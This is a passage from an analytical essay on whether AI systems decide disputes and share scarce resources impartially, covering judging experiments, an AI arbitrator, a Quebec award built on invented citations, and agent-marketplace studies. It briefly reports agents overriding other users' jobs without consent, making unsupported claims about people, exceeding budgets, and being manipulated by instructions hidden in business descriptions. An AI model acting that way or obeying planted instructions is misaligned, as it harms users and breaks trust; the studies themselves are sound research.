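No published study seems to have compared models' neutrality scores with how they decide cases. Researchers could test the decisions with pairs of permit applications that differ only in the applicant. For example, a gun club and an abortion-rights group might each ask to use a public hall, with the same dates, noise and insurance. Each model would decide the two applications in separate sessions, and researchers would count how often the decision changed with the applicant and which side benefited.

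Suppose a model with a high neutrality score approves 70 per cent of gun clubs and 71 per cent of abortion-rights groups, while a low-scoring model approves 60 per cent and 75 per cent. That pattern would support using the scores if it held across many models. With only three models, ranking them by score and by fairness would produce the same order by chance one time in six. Models from the same developer probably share their leanings, so the study would also need models from several developers.

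Researchers should also vary the rule. If the gap between applicants appeared under "permits for suitable events" but disappeared under a precise checklist, agencies could reduce the effect of a model's politics by writing more precise rules. Researchers would have to give each model the instructions it will have in the job, because the replication showed how much instructions alone can change the results. They should also choose the neutrality test before they see the decisions, since with several tests, one is likely to fit by chance.

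If a model's scores on political questions were unrelated to its decisions, an agency that wants an AI for permit appeals would learn more by swapping the names on its own old files and checking whether the model's decisions change than by asking the model about the death penalty. The scores might still be useful for assessing an AI that briefs ministers.

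## Whether AI systems decide disputes impartially

A more direct test of whether an AI model favours one party is to give it a whole case and see which party it rules for. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They gave it an appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments.

### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants and two precedents

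The appeal closely follows the real one brought by Momčilo Perišić, who headed the Yugoslav army's general staff. He had supplied Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians, and an international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The main issue on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment that varied an earlier ruling and the defendant. Some participants read a ruling that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports upholding the conviction. Others read a ruling that it is necessary, which supports reversing it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the war's violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal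 and showed no remorse.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. For the last two rows, Posner and Saran report only the gaps between groups, but the percentages follow from their regression results.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
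| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

When precedent supported the conviction, every judge upheld it for Vuković, but only 40 per cent did for Horvat. For GPT-4o, the difference was one run out of 25. The judges also upheld Horvat's conviction more often when precedent opposed it than when precedent supported it. This makes little sense and may be due to chance, since each version had about eight judges. In the student experiment for *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) found that students responded to precedent but not to sympathy.

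Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism, which in this experiment means following the precedent and ignoring anything the law treats as irrelevant. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and many realists think they should.

GPT-4o was only a moderate formalist, upholding the conviction in 76 per cent of runs even when the precedent supported reversal. This was not strictly an error, because the precedents were persuasive rather than binding. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding convictions because appeals courts usually do. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of a judge, it followed the reversal precedent much more often. But the defendant's character then affected its decisions. It became more likely to endorse the conviction if the defendant was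 sympathetic, the opposite of the judges' bias.

Simply telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy, as real judges do, had no such effect. Its explanations mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work, then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt.

Other models were less consistent. When Posner and Saran gave the full case file to four of them, at two settings each, the defendant's character affected the outcome in four of the eight tests, once in the reverse direction. It had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro at either setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about character because it was given summaries of the longest documents. That seems doubtful, since the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

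### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more common kind of case than a war-crimes appeal. A passenger is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law, as it stood at the time of the original experiment, would cap it at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

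In some versions the judge sits in Wyoming, where a precise rule requires applying the law of the state where the accident happened. In others the judge sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard, the "most significant relationship" test, tells the judge to use the law of whichever state is most closely tied to the dispute. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both people lived. The versions also differ in where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, for example a paramedic or a drug dealer.

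GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and always reached the answer the designers considered correct. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment reached that answer about half the time.

| Law the judge had to apply | GPT-5 correct | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 100 of 100 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| South Dakota's standard | 100 of 100 | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| Both | 200 of 200 | 32 of 61 (52%) |

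Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or on the judges. The judges seem to have disliked the cap itself. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent.

The gap between GPT-5 and the judges is probably smaller than it appears from these totals. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it lets a court consider where the injury happened and which state has the better law. A judge who applied the law of the state where the accident happened may have been exercising discretion rather than making a mistake. Wyoming's rule leaves much less discretion, but only 13 judges had to apply it. The 200 runs also come from one model deciding variations of one case, so they are not comparable to 200 different judges.

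Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, and six other models scored between 50 and 92 per cent. None of them was swayed by sympathy. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it always followed South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule. It apparently preferred the law of the state where the parties lived, regardless of what the governing law required. Its decisions did not favour either party because of who they were.

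### Whether ignoring sympathy is good judging

A formalist would say that GPT-4o treated the two defendants as a judge should. Horvat's reconciliation work came after the war, so it is poor evidence of whether he aided crimes during it. If the law and the evidence of wartime conduct are the same for both men, a judge who frees Horvat but not Vuković gives Horvat's appeal extra weight because of who he is.

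Realists reply that human judges depart from the law for good reasons, such as preventing unjust results and keeping the public's confidence. Posner and Saran lean towards this view. They argue that if GPT-4o was a better judge than the professionals, then so were the students, which they find implausible. But students might be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm and still be much worse at running a trial or assessing a witness, neither of which the experiment tested.

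The car accident is a stronger example for realists. A judge who avoids the cap because it denies a badly injured person full compensation could do the same for any victim, likeable or not. This is impartial between people, but it disregards the legislature's limit and makes compensation depend on which judge hears the case. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court dealt with the injustice openly and for everyone by striking down the cap as a violation of the right to a jury trial. An AI that applied the law as written would presumably have kept enforcing the cap until then.

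Ignoring sympathy counts as impartiality when the law makes sympathy irrelevant, as it did in deciding Horvat's guilt, but it would be a failure of judgment where remorse or hardship legitimately matters, such as in sentencing or a claim for extra water. Posner and Saran would limit AI judges to low-stakes disputes that people can settle by applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

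### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, announced on 3 November 2025 that its AI arbitrator was available. According to the announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it initially handled only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents. Both parties have to opt in.

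The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes. The AI then prepares a case summary and a timeline, and the parties can comment on both. The parties then see nothing more until the final award. The AI summarises and analyses the key issues, with edits and feedback from a human arbitrator, and drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the award.

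The parties' checks should catch a misread invoice, but only the human arbitrator can catch a bad inference, because the parties never see the AI's analysis. The system also learned from the association's past construction awards. If past arbitrators tended to believe large builders over small subcontractors, the AI could have learned the same bias, and an arbitrator with similar experience might not notice it in a draft.

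The association puts the savings at 35 to 45 per cent of the cost and 20 to 25 per cent of the time. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed similar figures to "early testing". It gives no number of cases with these figures and does not report how often arbitrators revise the AI's drafts.

The rate at which arbitrators revise the AI's drafts would be useful but hard to interpret by itself. If they changed only two drafts in 100, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be skimming them. The association could find out by planting a serious error in each of 20 practice files. If arbitrators caught 18 of the errors, their review would be a real safeguard, but if they caught five, the AI would in effect be deciding many of the cases.

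### The Quebec award that cited imaginary cases

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court ruled on a case in which an arbitrator appeared to have left the decision to AI. A company that provides housing for adults in the care of the public health service had sought payment, estimated at C$1,225,000, for a period when it had places available but received nothing. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the formal complaint had arrived years after the contract's 90-day deadline.

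He supported the legal reasoning in his award with one article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and none of the decisions existed. The health service argued that the court needed expert evidence before concluding that the arbitrator had used AI. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed, inferring from the false references that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. On 22 April 2026 he annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (Sookman, 2026) reproduces the court's main findings in English.

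Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award drafted by AI, apparently the first time a state court has done so. The parties were entitled to have the arbitrator decide the case himself. The court did not find that the award was biased or that the claim should have succeeded. Quebec's courts may not reopen the merits of an arbitration, and a surprising or legally weak award can still stand. The arbitrator's result may have been defensible, since Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the court considered the 90-day deadline valid.

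The ruling doesn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. Sheehan left open the possibility of a different outcome if an arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a less important point. Here the false authorities were central to the reasoning, and a proper check might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

Arbitrators' overreliance on AI will be harder to prove in future cases. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect it without glaring signs such as invented citations. An arbitrator who signs an accurate AI draft without reading it has delegated just as much as one who signs a draft with invented citations, but leaves no such evidence. A record of the draft and every change to it would help, if a court could see it.

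### Why an unbiased draft is not enough

The Quebec parties had chosen a person from an agreed list, whereas parties who use the association's service know about the AI and agree to it. Their consent also keeps the service outside the usual meaning of governing AI, since everyone it binds has chosen it. That could change if large builders required AI arbitration in their standard contracts, because a small subcontractor who needs the work may have little choice. In the water case, nobody opts in.

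Written reasons let the losing side check a decision. If the Quebec arbitrator had issued only a result, nobody could have looked up the authorities he cited. But reasons can hide the real cause of a decision. In the war-crimes experiment, no judge's explanation mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected many of their decisions, and three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. GPT-4o's explanations always matched its decisions, which is reassuring but does not prove that the explanations describe how it reached those decisions.

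People also need a way to correct mistakes that don't come from prejudice against a party. GPT-4.1's preference for the law of the parties' home state would harm someone every time it led the model to apply the wrong law. Arbitration offers little protection, because a Quebec court will not annul an award merely for a legal error. Another copy of the same model would probably repeat the mistake on appeal, so a person or a different system has to do the review.

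Someone must also be accountable for the decision. The association holds its human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors, and treats the award as the arbitrator's own. An arbitrator can explain a decision, lose future appointments or step aside because of a connection to a party. These safeguards don't help much if the arbitrator has too little time to read the file. The parties would also need to know about the AI system's connections, such as whether it runs on the same model as one side's agent.

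### Swapping the parties

The most informative test would use matched cases that differ only in the identities of the parties. Suppose a subcontractor claims $80,000 from a builder for extra work. In one version, the subcontractor is a family firm and the builder is a national company that often uses the arbitration service. In the other, the two firms swap roles, but the contract, evidence and arguments stay the same. An impartial decider should side with the subcontractor equally often in both versions.

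GPT-5 comes close to passing such a test in the car-accident case, because its decision was the same whichever party was more sympathetic. But the case seems to have been easy for the model, and favouritism can more easily affect decisions in close cases under vague standards. Researchers should also change one characteristic at a time. Horvat and Vuković differed in nationality as well as remorse, so the experiment comparing them cannot show which difference influenced the judges.

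Some decisions will change by chance. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same settings, 24 outcomes were different, so researchers would need to run each version more than once. If 24 of 100 decisions changed on a simple repeat and 26 changed after a swap, identity would hardly matter. If 40 changed after the swap, and 35 of those changes favoured the national company, that would be strong evidence of bias.

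Human arbitrators would notice if they received the same case twice, so researchers would have to give each one a single version at random. A standard test needs nearly 400 decisions on each version to reliably detect a difference between a party winning 50 per cent of the time and 60 per cent. Even the 299 judges from seven countries in Spamann and colleagues' *Judges in the Lab* (2021) would each have to decide several different cases to provide that many decisions.

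The comparison should include current models, human arbitrators working alone and human arbitrators revising AI drafts, since the association's service uses the last arrangement. Suppose the national company's advantage was ten percentage points with humans alone, two with the AI alone and nine with humans revising the AI's drafts. The reviewers would be restoring most of the favouritism the AI had avoided. Parties would then have to decide how much favouritism to accept in return for having a person responsible for the award.

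## Whether agents that each serve one user can share resources fairly

People settle most disputes over shared resources without a judge or an arbitrator. Forty researchers who need the same computers overnight, for example, usually agree among themselves who gets to use them. Defenders of loyal agents hope that AI can do much of this negotiating, as in Krier's example of a truck that bargains with residents over its fumes. If every user has an agent on their side and every agent follows the same rules, the result should be fair without a central authority deciding who deserves what.

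Testing whether agents that each serve one user can share resources fairly requires measuring how gains are distributed as well as their total. If ten users of a service each gain $10, the total gain is $100. If one user gains $150 and the other nine gain nothing, the total is higher, but few people would call the result fairer. Most experiments so far report totals, so they provide more evidence about waste than about fairness.

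### A market where the fastest reply wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. If a customer wanted flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music, for example, their agent searched a directory, messaged some businesses, received offers and paid for one.

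The researchers scored each purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what it is worth to the customer to get everything they asked for, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who gets them for $10 with music and outdoor seating gains $12. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant with no music loses $10. Adding up these scores gives the customers' total welfare.

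When the search tool gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total welfare. Total welfare fell with ordinary keyword search, but the stronger models still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

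The businesses fared much less equally. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as replying later. A family restaurant with better and cheaper food could lose almost every order to a chain if the restaurant takes a minute to answer and the chain takes a second. The rules were the same for every business and the customers' agents were loyal, but those agents settled too early.

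Customers whose agents were easy to manipulate were also at risk. In another test, some businesses invented awards or hid instructions to AI agents in their business descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid these businesses, while the tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more willing to wait for a second offer. The market could also make them wait by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together. That would probably help, because the strongest models showed little preference for any position when they saw three identical businesses in one list. Stock exchanges have tried something similar. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes auctions that treat all orders within a short interval as simultaneous, so that arriving a microsecond earlier brings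 no advantage. The drawback is that no new price can form until the interval ends.

### What a weaker agent costs its user

The restaurant experiment compared models by giving each its own market, so it didn't test what happens when a user with a weak agent meets one with a strong agent.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested this by having nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To measure how much a user loses by having a weak agent, they compared deals between two agents running DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker model, either GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models.

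Users with weak buying agents paid 1 to 2 per cent more than they would have with a strong one, while weak selling agents accepted 7 to 14 per cent less. Houses must dominate these figures, because the average price was about $1.4 million. Two per cent of that price is nearly $30,000. But the comparison covers only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed.

Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. The same model could also serve two users unequally, because agents with larger budgets bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest.

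GPT-3.5 was already old when Zhu and colleagues tested it, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about today's models. A newer experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), used stronger models, real people and real belongings. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded for a week in December 2025 without consulting them. In the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

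The company ran three other versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of them, each person's agent had an equal chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
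| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Rated fairness of deals (4 is even-handed) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average item cost about $20, so a buyer or seller with the weaker agent lost 12 or 13 per cent of the price. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

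People did not notice that they were losing, and rated the deals equally fair with either model. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. This is a problem for Krier's expectation that competition will drive out poor agents, because users have to know an agent is failing them before they can leave it for that reason. It also makes user satisfaction weak evidence that a market is fair.

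The sample was small, and colleagues trading ping-pong balls are probably gentler with one another than companies would be. The price estimates may also be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities as well as at bargaining. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model is worth the money. Still, everyone had a loyal agent and traded under the same rules, and because the models were assigned at random, differences between users are unlikely to explain why people with the better model got better prices.

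### One agent each or one agent for everyone

Giving everyone an equally good agent would not be enough if the agents then got in one another's way. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user has their own agent with a single agent that serves everyone. They ran 77 simulated scenarios with models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in four settings:

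- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for.
- Programmers all want their fixes added to a piece of software before a deadline.
- Urgent patients call a clinic that is already fully booked.
- Groups of people place a shared food order or book a trip.

The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result in the first two settings. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The agents in the teams could message one another.

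| Setting | Opus 5, one for everyone | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for everyone | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as asking to pay more than an equal share so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent responsible for ordering often placed the order before reading the message.

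With the token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen. No agent was responsible for deciding whose work mattered most. When the researchers added a lead agent and told it to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

The clinic's agents improved even without a leader. The researchers told every agent not to offer urgent patients alternatives such as a waiting list in place of an appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above what the single agent achieved without those instructions. Loyal agents can therefore share a resource well, but they seem to need a common procedure that covers who goes first. Aldridge observes that existing technical standards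 let agents use tools, make payments and prove their identity, but do not determine who gets something that several agents want.

A single agent for everyone has a different problem. When it decides whose job runs tonight and whose waits, it governs the group and is no longer anyone's personal agent. Its users would then have good reason to ask it for the same impartiality they expect from the water authority's AI.

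Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured the group's total, which can hide unfair treatment of individual users. In the token setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without those users' agreement four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher totals than runs of the same scenario without it.

Only the token setting included a measure of how evenly users benefited, the Jain index. For results *x*₁ to *x*ₙ it is

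(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n* × (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²))

The index is 1 if everyone does equally well and, with four users, 0.25 if one of them gets everything. Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. But even this index depends on what *x* measures. In the water case, if *x* is the number of units each party gets, capped equal awards score 1 and proportional shares score 0.93. If *x* is the fraction of each claim that the authority meets, proportional shares score 1 and capped equal awards score 0.91.

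The experiment has other limits. AI models helped write the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether an agent had agreed to lose a job, and no one checked its decisions against human judgement. The requests also left room for useful compromises, which real users with sharply opposed interests may not have.

The agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. In the food and travel setting, this happened in 58 per cent of the Opus 5 teams' runs and 53 per cent of the Sonnet 5 teams', as judged by Opus 5. The researchers did not establish whether these claims made the results worse. But when there is too little for everyone, an agent has a reason to exaggerate what its user needs.

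### When the households' agent claims 900 units

Some neutral rules let an agent gain by lying. For example, the households' agent in the water case might realize that nobody checks the claims and ask for all 900 units instead of 500.

| | Hospital | Farms | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares, honest claims | 193 | 386 | 321 |
| Proportional shares, households claim 900 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
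| Capped equal awards, honest claims | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Capped equal awards, households claim 900 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Under proportional shares, the lie gains the households 129 units, 43 from the hospital and 86 from the farms. The other agents would soon learn to do the same. If every party claims all 900 units, each gets 300. That is the same result as capped equal awards, except that the authority no longer knows how much water anyone needs.

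Under proportional shares, an honest agent therefore gets its user less water than it could by lying, so a loyal agent has an incentive to lie. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no party can ever do better by misreporting what it wants. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) lists the proportional rule among those that are not strategy-proof.

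Capped equal awards pass this test in a shortage, because a party's claim only limits its own award. The households get 300 whether they claim 500 or 900, and less if they claim less than 300. The economist Yves Sprumont studied a general version called the uniform rule, which gives the same awards in a shortage. When there is more than the parties want and all of it must be allocated, each party receives the larger of the amount it wants and a common level.

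*The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) proved that only the uniform rule is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous. Efficient here means that in a shortage nobody receives more than they want, and anonymous means that the parties' names make no difference. *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) showed that the result also holds when some technical conditions on what people want are loosened.

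The theorem assumes that each party cares only about its own share and has "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that it prefers more up to some amount and less beyond it. With 1,000 units to share, the hospital gets its full 300 and the others get 350 each. If the hospital claims 400, all three get about 333. The extra 33 units are a nuisance if the hospital has nowhere to put them, but it profits if it can sell them to a golf course. The rule gives the hospital a reason to report truthfully how much it wants, which may be much more than its patients need.

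The authority also has to know who the claimants are. Suppose the households split into an eastern and a western group, each with its own agent and a claim of 250. Capped equal awards would then give each of the four parties 225, so the households would get 450 units instead of 300. Proportional shares would still give them 321. Copying an AI agent costs very little, so a rule that resists false claims may still need strong protection against fake agents.

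Pipes and pumps restrict what an authority can deliver. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen, 2026) extends the result to cases with further limits on the shares. For two to six parties, a version of the uniform rule is still the only one that is efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof, as long as the limits treat everyone alike. The limits would meet this condition if every pipe had the same maximum flow, but not if the hospital alone had a narrower pipe.

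An authority could still favor the hospital by meeting its claim first and then dividing the rest by capped equal awards. With 700 units, the hospital would get 300 and the others 200 each, instead of 233 for everyone. The farms and the households would still gain nothing by lying. This rule isn't anonymous, so Sprumont's theorem doesn't cover it. The authority would also have to check that the hospital isn't selling water.

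Some economists accept a weaker standard than strategy-proofness. According to *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024), people may fail to exploit a rule because they know too little about what others will do or because the calculation is too hard. These limits are less reassuring when the claimant is software. Aldridge tested a method for assigning ten scarce pairs of headphones to ten AI shoppers, and it left one shopper worse off than a random draw would have. A blind search through 200,000 false reports, which a person would be unlikely to attempt but an agent could run quickly, found one that made this shopper substantially better off.

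### Whether an AI should choose the rule

If agents can't share water by themselves, the authority's AI has to divide it, and someone might suggest letting that AI choose the rule as well. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what AI models consider fair. It put questions from an earlier study of 150 people to seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, and tested five more as a check.

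In each question, four pirates have divided ten pieces of treasure. The person or model plays one of the pirates and learns what each item is worth to that pirate. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 and the pirate gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This share is "proportional" because it is worth more than $59, a quarter of the total. But the pirate might still prefer someone else's share. A stricter test is whether the division is "envy-free", meaning that no pirate prefers another's share. Other questions use looser standards, such as whether the division would be envy-free if one item were removed from the share a pirate envies.

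People and models ranked these standards in a similar order, but most models were much stricter. Those models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions and usually rejected divisions that met only looser standards, which people accepted about half the time. A model's answer matched the corresponding person's only 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and the most advanced models did no better than small ones.

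Models were also less generous than people. In some questions, a pirate could offer to swap shares. Most models never made a swap in which they lost out and another pirate gained, though a fair number of people did. All the models took more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half of them.

The way the researchers asked the question changed the answers. The table shows how often people and three of the models judged a division fair. Declining to swap counted as judging it fair.

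| | Saw only their own share | Saw every share | Asked if their share was acceptable | Asked whether to swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

People are also sensitive to how the question is asked, so this failing is not unique to AI. The change in the models' reasons matters more for an authority. The three models whose reasoning the researchers examined tended to check whether a share was proportional or envy-free when asked if it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked about a swap. An official could therefore change the standard of fairness by rewording a prompt, without realising there was a choice to make. Han and colleagues recommend that designers treat the wording as part of the system and have the model state which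 standard it applied.

The models in this experiment were recipients rather than allocators. A pirate that never gives anything away may be doing what a loyal agent should, so the lack of generosity is better evidence of how a model would act as the farms' agent than as the authority's AI. The questions also left out need and merit, so we can't tell from them whether a model would put a hospital first.

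Insisting on a strict standard of fairness could cause trouble for both allocators and personal agents. If two villages need one mobile pump, the village that doesn't get it will envy the other. An allocator that insisted on an envy-free division might therefore leave the pump in the depot, and a personal agent might reject a compromise that its user would gladly have accepted.

A council can choose the rule, so there is little need for an AI to do it. A few lines of ordinary software can then calculate capped equal awards, and anyone can check the result. A language model is more useful for reading the claims, which arrive as letters, meter readings and medical records. It has discretion when it reads them, for example in deciding whether the households' evidence supports a claim of 900.

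### A basic agent for everyone

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways some people could have an advantage over others: having an agent at all, having a better one, or being able to run more of them. Project Deal shows the effect of quality, and the households that split in two show the effect that the number of agents can have.

One remedy is "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to a useful agent. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Either would most help people who have no agent, such as a pensioner who gives up on a long benefits form. Either would help less when agents compete, because richer users could still buy better ones. The employees with Haiku had a competent agent but still lost money to those with Opus.

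A single public agent could also leave everyone dependent on one supplier, and Sharp and colleagues point out that governments have a mixed record of providing digital services. They also worry that acting early means regulating a technology nobody yet understands well, but that the patterns may be hard to change by the time the effects are clear.

Another weakness of identical agents is that they tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to place a job with one of two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. After the agents saw a shared record of an earlier success, all nine chose the larger option in all 24 runs, so six jobs got done when eight could have been. The researchers also tried giving each agent a private random number and sending those with numbers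 below 0.22 to the smaller option, which would be two of the nine on average.

Crowding can particularly hurt the users of AI agents. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) put people and agents on the same simulated roads. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. Groups that included people had lower total costs than groups of agents alone, but when there were many agents, their journeys cost more than the people's. A district that gave every resident the same free agent might see a similar effect at the pharmacy or on the motorway.

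Governments could instead limit how powerful an agent may be or how many one user can run. Such limits would help against the split households if the authority can tell which user each agent serves. But the limits might also hold back useful work, such as scheduling a hospital's operations with hundreds of agents.

Rules that leave little room for cleverness may be a better remedy where an authority can impose them. Under capped equal awards, the households' agent gets 300 units however capable it is, provided it files one claim and doesn't ask for too little. Fixed prices have a similar effect in shops. But such rules don't suit every case. Nobody can set a price in advance for a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needs repairs, and a strong agent could still help its user by writing a more persuasive account of hardship.

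### Experiments that could settle the question

No experiment described here tests the whole claim, which would require users with different means and opposed interests, and a neutral rule for dividing a scarce resource. A good test would give claimants the same true needs and randomly assign them strong or weak agents, as in Project Deal. Researchers would repeat the same shortages under different rules and record what each claimant received and the total.

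Suppose claimants with strong agents get 60 more units than those with weak agents under proportional shares, but only two more under capped equal awards. That would suggest a well-chosen rule can make up for unequal agents. If the gap under capped equal awards were still 40 units, perhaps because strong agents persuade the authority to recognise extra claimants, claimants with weak agents would need better ones, or the authority would need better checks.

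The test should also include a single agent that serves everyone, with the same instructions as the separate agents. *Worse Together* suggests that much of the single agent's advantage comes from a clear order of priority. If separate agents with the same order of priority did as well for the worst-off user, there would be little reason to put one system in charge of everybody. If some users still went without, the case for an impartial allocator would be much stronger.

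Outside the laboratory, Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how agent use varies with income and how far free agents fall behind paid ones. Users can't reliably report the difference, because the employees in Project Deal didn't notice it. A regulator could do what Anthropic did and run a sample of real negotiations twice, once with the user's own agent and once with the best one on the market, then compare the prices.

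## Whether one model can serve in both roles

A few companies supply the most capable AI models, and they sell them to both private customers and public bodies. The farms' agent and the authority's AI may therefore be the same model with different instructions. One copy would write the farms' claim, and another would help decide how much water they get.

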